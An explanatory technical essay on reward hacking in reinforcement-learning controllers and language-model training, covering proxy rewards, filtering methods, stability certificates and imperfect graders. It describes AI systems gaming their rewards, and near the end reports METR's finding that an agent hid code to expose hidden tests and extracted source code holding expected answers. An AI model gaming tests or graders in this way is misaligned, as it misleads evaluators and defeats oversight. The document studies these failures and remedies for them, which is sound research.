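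Very few proxy rewards are unhackable when the controller can be any stochastic policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that rank these policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, unless one return never changes. For a finite list of candidate controllers, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

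The definition covers mild cases as well as absurd ones. Suppose the true cost on the small plant is $x^2 + u^2$, but the designer trains with $x^2 + 0.1u^2$. Moving the gain from 1.618 to 1.864 lowers the proxy cost by 7 per cent and raises the true cost by 8 per cent, from 4.236 to 4.559. Few engineers would call this gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and co-authors, which compares the outcome with a reference policy. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference. By this standard, the gain of 1.864 is worse than a reference gain of 1.5 (true cost 4.333) but far better than a reference gain of 1.125 (true cost 9.667).

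### A wrong formula, a corrupted sensor or a flawed simulator

In some cases the reward formula is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI trained a learner on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. In a battle simulation based on StarCraft II, the trained units were rewarded for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate in order to damage them again.

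An omission from the reward formula can damage a real machine. Dharna and colleagues quote Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on DeepMind's tokamak project, about an early controller that kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No plasma engineer would have used the coils that way, but neither the reward nor the permitted actions ruled it out. The physicists asked the team not to repeat the experiment, and the team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

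Even a correct reward formula can give the wrong reward if the measurements are false. In one experiment, people watched a simulated claw through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The learner put the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Learners can also exploit faults in the simulator, even when the reward formula and its measurements are sound. Teams playing hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics program learned to ride on top of boxes, because the program let players push themselves along without touching the ground. They also pushed ramps through the walls and out of the playing area. In the StarCraft simulation, one group of learners ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program took over and fought well on their behalf. A learned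 controller with a competent backup could have the same incentive to give up control if its reward counts the steps on which the backup acts.

A controller can also exploit errors in a simulator that was fitted to data. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The player found ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from firing, which do not work in the real game. An engineer who trains a controller on a fitted model of a machine runs the same risk, because training favours states where the model's errors increase the reward.

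Each cause of reward gaming needs a different check. If the reward formula is wrong, the reward matches every instrument reading, and the problem shows only in the controller's behaviour or in measures the formula left out. An independent sensor can expose a false measurement. An advantage that comes from a simulator flaw disappears on the real plant or in a simulator with different code.

Such checks need to be repeated if the learner later improves. Gaming can become more common as models grow more complex, according to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), as cited in Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski's *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). Dharna and colleagues give an example from the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new learner succeeded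 in 40 per cent of its attempts, far more than earlier ones, by eating a hallucinogenic monster on the first level and waiting until some other creature looked like the Oracle. The earlier algorithms had the same reward but did not discover this method.

### Gaming or poor training?

A controller that does the wrong thing may be maximising a bad reward, or it may have failed to maximise a good one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for temporal-difference learning, separates the two cases by changing one number. A learner starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. Reaching the opposite corner takes at least eight steps and ends the run with a reward of 10. Two pits also end the run, normally with a reward of $-10$, and the nearest is four steps from the start. Every other step gives a reward of $-0.1$, and $\gamma = 0.95$.

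With a pit reward of $R$, the two shortest routes have these returns:

$$\text{goal: } 10\gamma^7 - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^7}{1-\gamma} = 6.38, \qquad \text{pit: } R\,\gamma^3 - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} = 0.857R - 0.285 .$$

They are equal at $R = 7.774$. Above that value the pit is optimal, and below it the goal is.

Jueng trained the learner for 600 runs with ten random seeds at each setting. At $R = 20$ every learner ended in the pit. The reward was at fault, because this was the correct policy for the reward as written, with a return of 16.86. At $R = 5$ every learner also ended in a pit, although the pit was worth only 4.00 against 6.38 for the goal. The pit was closer and ended the run, so the learners rarely reached the goal and its value did not spread back to the start. Jueng at first mistook the result at $R = 5$ for reward hacking.

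A poorly chosen reward has to be improved, whereas a learner that has missed the best policy for its reward needs more exploration. Jueng distinguishes the two cases by computing the optimal policy, which requires a model of the grid. Without a plant model, a tester can instead use the training reward to score both the learned controller and one that does the job as intended, such as the conventional controller already in use. If the conventional controller scores higher, the learner has not found the best policy for its reward, and more training may help. If the learned controller scores higher but does the job worse, the reward is wrong.

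### False bonuses for three simulated robots

Opryshko and colleagues built false rewards into three standard control tasks to see whether TD3, the actor-critic algorithm with paired critics, would find them. The tasks were Reacher, a jointed arm that moves its tip to a randomly placed target; Ant, a four-legged walker; and HalfCheetah, the running robot from earlier examples.

| Task | What triggers the false bonus | Size of the bonus | What it represents |
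|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | The tip stays in one small region for 15 steps | 50, once | A hidden button that alters the reward |
| Ant | Total contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | Motion sensors that hard impacts overload |
| HalfCheetah | Front tip lower than −0.23 and forward speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre of the tip's depth below zero | An optical speed sensor too close to the ground |

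Random movements rarely trigger any of these bonuses. TD3 finds Reacher's button when the target happens to lie inside the region. The arm then holds still there to earn the ordinary reward and receives the extra 50 as well. In the other two tasks, the robot must run fast to trigger the bonus, so it can do so only as the controller improves. The false rewards are then much larger than the real ones. At the thresholds, Ant's bonus is 4,000 points per step and HalfCheetah's is 230, while running forward earns points per step roughly equal to the robot's speed.

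The researchers trained ten seeds per task and reported both the observed return, which includes the bonus, and the true return, which excludes it. For comparison, they trained another TD3 learner, the "oracle", on the true reward alone. Ordinary TD3 gamed all three tasks. On Ant, its true return was below the oracle's, and the researchers suspect that seeking hard impacts makes the gait unreliable. The paper gives these returns only as curves, with 95 per cent confidence bands.

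### Filtering out suspect transitions

Their remedy, Modification-Considering Value Learning, checks measured transitions before the learner may train on them. It keeps a model of the reward, fitted to past data. When an observed reward differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, the program carries out four steps:

1. Copy the learner twice, and train one copy on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new transition.
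2. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. Score the runs with the current reward model and critic, both frozen during the check.
4. Keep the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise discard it and restart the run.

If the new transition is a press of Reacher's button, the copy trained with it learns to go to the button instead of the target. The frozen reward model does not account for the bonus, so it gives this copy a lower score. Each copy needs many training updates before the difference shows. A check after a single update failed because the policy changes only after the critic has learned to assign a high value to the false bonus, and by then the scoring model has learned to do the same.

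With this filter, TD3 reached a true return comparable to the oracle's on all three tasks, though its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower but within the confidence band. A policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so the filter did not succeed simply by keeping the policy from changing.

If the score of each copy's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected return, the difference between two scores is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The filter therefore rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and it never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

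The size of $\varepsilon$ is the difficulty. With test runs of $n$ steps, exact dynamics and enough runs to average out chance, Opryshko and colleagues show that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q ,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic, measured against the true reward. For Ant and HalfCheetah they used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 1000$, which makes $2\varepsilon$ about $200\,\varepsilon_R$. If the reward model is wrong by 1 at its worst point, the bound permits a loss of 200. A HalfCheetah running steadily at a speed of 6 has a discounted return of about 600. The researchers expect the real error to be smaller, since the two scores share many of the same mistakes. But the limit applies to each accepted transition separately, so small losses could add up over a long training.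 Transitions whose rewards look normal skip the check altogether.

The reward model must also be trained first on data free of gaming. For the three robots, 30,000 to 100,000 steps of random movement were enough, because random movement rarely triggers the bonus. In one of the grid tasks, the filter had no effect without this initial training. The method suits a sensor that fails under rare conditions, but it cannot correct a reward formula that is wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where a model that has learned to value the extra points would also give a high reward to circling for more.

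Much of the benefit may come from the clean data rather than the filter. In another test, the researchers froze the reward model after initial training, removed the filter and let TD3 learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched the oracle's true return on all three robots, though a few more seeds ended badly. In one Ant seed, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true return collapsed. The filter showed its clearest advantage in a grid task where the reward model had learned the true reward poorly.

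Using the filter on a real machine would also require a model of the machine. Each check for Ant or HalfCheetah takes 20,000 training updates and up to 200,000 simulated steps, and all three robot experiments ran those steps in the exact simulator. The checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The researchers replaced the simulator with a model learned from data only in a small grid task. The filter still worked, because the model only has to rank the two policies correctly. The experiments did not test whether a learned model of a robot would do so.

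## Which guarantees survive when the reward is gamed?

A filter on training data can't catch every false reward, so an operator may install a controller that games its reward without anyone noticing. Some guarantees still hold for such a controller, and a simple way to find them is to check whether the statement of each guarantee mentions the reward.

A Lyapunov stability proof holds no matter how training produced the policy, because Lyapunov's conditions refer only to the state, the closed loop and the function $L$. Long and colleagues study policies trained on discounted costs, but their stability theorem includes neither the cost nor the discount factor. A controller that is proven stable may still perform poorly. On the plant $x' = 2x + u$, a controller with a gain of 1.01 is asymptotically stable but takes 390 steps to come within 2 per cent of the target. Some tasks also have no equilibrium.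 The Half-Cheetah is supposed to run, so a proof that it converges to a resting state would show that it fails at its task.

Bounds on return, by contrast, apply only to the reward as written. The theorem that limits the return lost through critic errors compares the controller with the best one for that reward, so the loss is zero if the critic has no errors. For the boat in CoastRunners, the theorem would then guarantee that it circles the lagoon in the highest-scoring way.

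Here is how the main guarantees divide:

| Guarantee | What it describes | If the controller games its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof about the intended equilibrium | True state | Holds, but doesn't show that the controller is useful |
| Proof that no trajectory enters a forbidden set | True state | Holds |
| Convergence through a backup controller (CALF-Wrapper) | True state | Holds, because the backup brings the plant to its goal |
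| Policy iteration yields only stabilising gains (linear plant, no discount) | State, by way of the cost | Holds for wrong weights, but not for a cost that is lowest at the wrong state |
| Failure rate estimated from test runs | Whatever the tester counts as failure | Holds if the tester judges failure without using the reward |
| Lyapunov candidate built from a critic | Nothing until someone checks it | Sound only if it passes a check about the intended equilibrium |
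| Mean cost tends to zero (Han and colleagues) | Cost | Holds for the proxy cost only |
| Limit on return lost through critic errors | Return | Holds for the proxy return only |
| Limit on return lost through an accepted transition (Opryshko and colleagues) | Intended return | Holds only if the scores are accurate for the intended reward |

The stability guarantee for policy iteration holds for any positive definite weights, so a designer who misjudges how heavily to penalise control effort still gets a stabilising gain.

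The guarantee in the last row concerns the outcome the designer wanted, so it seems the best one for a learner that may game its reward. However, measuring the error of the scores requires knowing the intended reward, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that this error is not guaranteed to be small in general.

### A valid certificate for the wrong resting point

Even a proof about the state depends on how someone measures the state. Suppose the small plant's sensor reads $y = x - 0.5$, so that it shows zero when the plant is half a unit from its target. In terms of the reading, the plant is

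$$y' = 2(y + 0.5) + u - 0.5 = 2y + u + 0.5 .$$

An action of $-0.5$ holds the reading at zero. If the cost is $y^2 + (u+0.5)^2$, which charges for a nonzero reading and for departing from the holding action, the optimal policy is $u = -1.618y - 0.5$. The loop is then

$$y' = 0.382\,y .$$

The function $L = y^2$ falls by 85 per cent at each step and satisfies Lyapunov's conditions at every nonzero reading. A verifier would prove this correctly, but the plant settles at $x = 0.5$. If the plant starts on target, the controller moves it to 0.309 in the first step and 0.427 in the second, and it continues towards 0.5.

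This is gaming in the strict sense. The policy $u = -1.618y - 0.809$ would bring the true state to zero. Once at rest, it would cost 0.5 per step by the proxy and nothing by the true cost $x^2 + u^2$. For the learned policy at rest, these two costs are swapped. The condition of Han and colleagues also holds if their cost is $y^2$, because the mean of $y^2$ tends to zero. Adding integral action wouldn't help, since it only forces the reading to zero.

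A tester cannot detect the fault from any record of readings and actions, because a different plant with a perfect sensor and a constant push of 0.5 would follow $x' = 2x + u + 0.5$ and produce the same numbers. The learned policy would be correct on that plant. To tell the two plants apart, the tester needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor, such as one made with a ruler held against the cart's track.

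A certificate must therefore refer to a measurement we have reason to trust, though the measurement need not be exact. If calibration shows that the sensor is never off by more than $b$, a proof that $y$ goes to zero also proves that the plant ends up within $b$ of its target. But calibration can't give a useful $b$ if the controller can cause the error itself, as the simulated claw did by moving between the camera and the object.

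The biased sensor also shows how to treat a certificate candidate built from a critic. The critic here is $J(x) = 4.236\,(x - 0.5)^2$, which is lowest at the wrong point. Long and colleagues re-centre a learned critic on the intended equilibrium with the formula

$$V(x) = \big|J(x) - J(0)\big| + \big|\varphi(x) - \varphi(0)\big| + \beta\|x\|^2 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the trained correction term and $\beta$ a small positive constant. Whatever the critic has learned, $V$ is zero at the intended equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease remains to be checked.

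Leaving out $\varphi$ and the small last term gives $V = 4.236\,|x^2 - x|$. From $x = 0.2$, where $V$ is 0.68, the loop moves to 0.385, where $V$ is 1.00, and later values of $V$ approach 1.06. All of these exceed the starting value, so the averaged condition fails for every horizon and every choice of weights. No correction term could make the condition hold, because the loop doesn't converge to zero. The check correctly rejects a candidate that came from a gamed reward, but it would have accepted the same critic if the tester had used $y$ instead of $x$.

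A check that excludes a ball around the equilibrium can miss the offset even when it uses the true state. With $L = |x|$, for example, the decrease condition holds at every state more than 0.5 from the target. Long and colleagues excluded such a ball from their sampled tests, so those tests could not have detected a resting point inside it.

### Training against the certificate check

A certificate can also fail because the learner has trained on the check itself. Long and colleagues suggest that future work use their generalised Lyapunov conditions to guide reward design. If the designer checks these conditions at sampled states and rewards the learner for passing, the check becomes another proxy reward.

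Suppose the check uses 20 fixed states of the small plant, from $-1$ to 1 in steps of 0.1 without zero, and requires $L = |x|$ to decrease at each. The reward also penalizes control effort. A sufficiently flexible policy can apply $-1.5x$ within 0.005 of each test state and do nothing elsewhere. It passes the check with very little effort, but $L$ doubles at about 90 per cent of the states between $-1$ and 1. A real neural network is smoother and would rarely be this extreme, but training still rewards it for using less control between the test states.

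The argument that bounds the fraction of states where a fitted Lyapunov function fails also applies to fitted controllers. Suppose a controller has 1,000 weights, each of which can take 1,000 values. If it satisfies the condition at 10,000 random training states, this proves only that the condition fails at no more than 69 per cent of states. The bound is even weaker if the learner can adjust $L$ as well as the policy.

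Training on counterexamples, as in neural Lyapunov control, doesn't have this problem. A verifier checks the final controller and Lyapunov function over the whole region, so it doesn't matter how the learner found them.

### Fresh states, complete verifiers and separate outcome measures

Testing on fresh states is the easiest remedy and needs no model. In the example above, one new random state would expose the fault nine times in ten. Rare failures are harder to find, and repeated testing weakens the evidence, as it did for the 100 saved controllers. If a designer tests each controller on 300 fresh states and retrains after each failed test, and every controller fails at 1 per cent of states, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is about 63 per cent. Fresh states also do not protect against a biased sensor if the tester measures them with that sensor.

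A complete verifier leaves no gaps between test states to exploit. But it needs equations or a fitted model with a proven error bound, and the neural certificates described earlier handled systems with at most eight state variables. The verifier also proves only the condition it is given, so for the biased sensor it would prove that $y^2$ decreases.

Formal mathematics has the same limitation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders for language models. It notes that the proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit in the survey reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

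An outcome measure kept out of training can reveal a wrong reward formula or a false sensor reading, which neither tests on new states nor a verifier would detect. This measure could be a laboratory analysis of the product for a distillation column, or a ruler measurement for a cart. However, it covers only the cases that someone measures, and it may share a fault with the training sensor, for instance if both are mounted on the same bent bracket. It also stops being independent once the designer uses it to choose among controllers.

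*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language-model task in which such a measure is exact. The model explains why a set of rules allows or blocks a request by citing the features that decided the case. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can compute which features matter. Training used a flawed score that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes an explanation insufficient, so this score can't detect padding.

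The flawed score used for training reached 0.940, which on its own would have made the run look successful, but the exact score, which training never used, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three decided the case. Language models trained on the exact score instead rose to 0.871 on average. In all ten replication runs, training on the flawed score gave worse results than training on the exact score. The gap varied in size and exceeded two standard errors in seven runs.

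Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the flawed score before training. It rated the worse of two explanations higher 20.8 per cent of the time. A control engineer could audit a reward the same way, by using a second instrument to check how the reward ranks pairs of measured states. With the biased sensor and states spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the state further from the target gives the reading closer to zero in 37.5 per cent of pairs.

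Such an audit covers only the cases available before training, and the trained policy may produce different ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader rejected 68 per cent of wrong responses from a weak language model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. The audit should therefore be repeated on runs of the trained controller.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and operate other software. An automatic grader, which this literature calls a verifier, checks each answer and returns the reward. These agents are hard to describe in control theory's terms. A coding agent's situation includes its instructions, the files it has changed and the servers it can reach, and nobody has agreed on a list of state variables that captures all of it. The agent finishes its task instead of settling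 at an equilibrium, and there is no accepted distance between a nearly correct program and a correct one. Lyapunov's conditions are defined in terms of a state, an equilibrium and a distance, so they can't be applied here, and calling such an agent "stable" is only an analogy.

The statistical theorems about test runs, including the $3/n$ rule, also hold for the agent if its tasks are drawn independently. As with controllers, the result depends on who decides what counts as a failure.

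The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) met this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

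| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The same runs thus give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve this, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the system was not far beyond the best existing ones.

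METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such human judgement is harder to game than hidden tests, but it is too slow and expensive to score every training run. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

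Published rates of gaming also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the lowest of the systems it names. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1 per cent for the same system on 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, with rates across systems ranging from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence about a different task.

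### Errors in the grader during training

The effect of a grader's errors on training depends more on their type than on their number, Gupta and Joshi conclude. Suppose the errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. On average, the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response shrinks by the factor

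$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the learning signal is 70 per cent of its full strength. Training then usually slows but still moves in the right direction, although in practice random errors can also lower the final accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for random errors, one of which needs only $\rho^-$.

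Errors that the language model can learn to trigger are far more harmful than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment in the survey, a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the language model didn't learn to exploit it. Random errors resemble zero-mean sensor noise, which leaves the controlled state centred on its target, while triggered errors resemble a bias that the controller can influence. This is only an analogy, so we can't use the damage in one setting to calculate the damage in the other.

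A theorem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) has a closer connection to the biased sensor. It concerns a fixed grader that accepts every correct response and perhaps some wrong ones. Two cases are identical except that all the accepted responses are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same probability distribution. No monitor that uses only those records can tell the cases apart, however complete the records are. The same reasoning showed that readings and actions can't distinguish a biased sensor from a constant push.

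Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. The guarantee would have to hold however the accepted responses divide into correct and wrong ones, and a correction that helps under one division does harm under another. The theorem doesn't rule out monitors that use outside knowledge, such as a reader who recognises an attempt to copy the hidden answers.

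Audits supply some of the missing information by revealing whether particular accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues use them to adjust each training step so that audited errors become less likely while the overall acceptance rate keeps growing at the same speed. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Under their assumptions,

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big),$$

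where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ a lower limit on its effectiveness, and $D$ an upper limit on the pressure towards errors that comes from the reward. With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, the limit on $q$ falls towards 10 per cent. With $\lambda\kappa = 0.1$ it tends to 100 per cent, which excludes nothing.

This is a stability result in the style of control theory, but it concerns the training process. The state is the share $q$ and the target is $q = 0$, so $q$ is also the distance to the target. The result doesn't describe what a trained agent will do over a long task. The proof also assumes that gradients are exact and that audits cover every kind of error the language model produces.

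Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose other digits were wrong. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of the responses, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when the audit covered every accepted response, and 95.2 per cent when it covered a random quarter of them. The theorem doesn't cover the partial audit, so only the experiment supports that last result.

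Occasional access to a trusted grader may not be enough when errors are easy to exploit. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a trusted grader at every tenth training step turned a permanent plateau into a temporary one, but preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the language model kept producing the trigger. Nearly all the training studies in the survey used language models from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found none that trained agents on long tasks with an imperfect grader, so how these results apply to such agents is untested.
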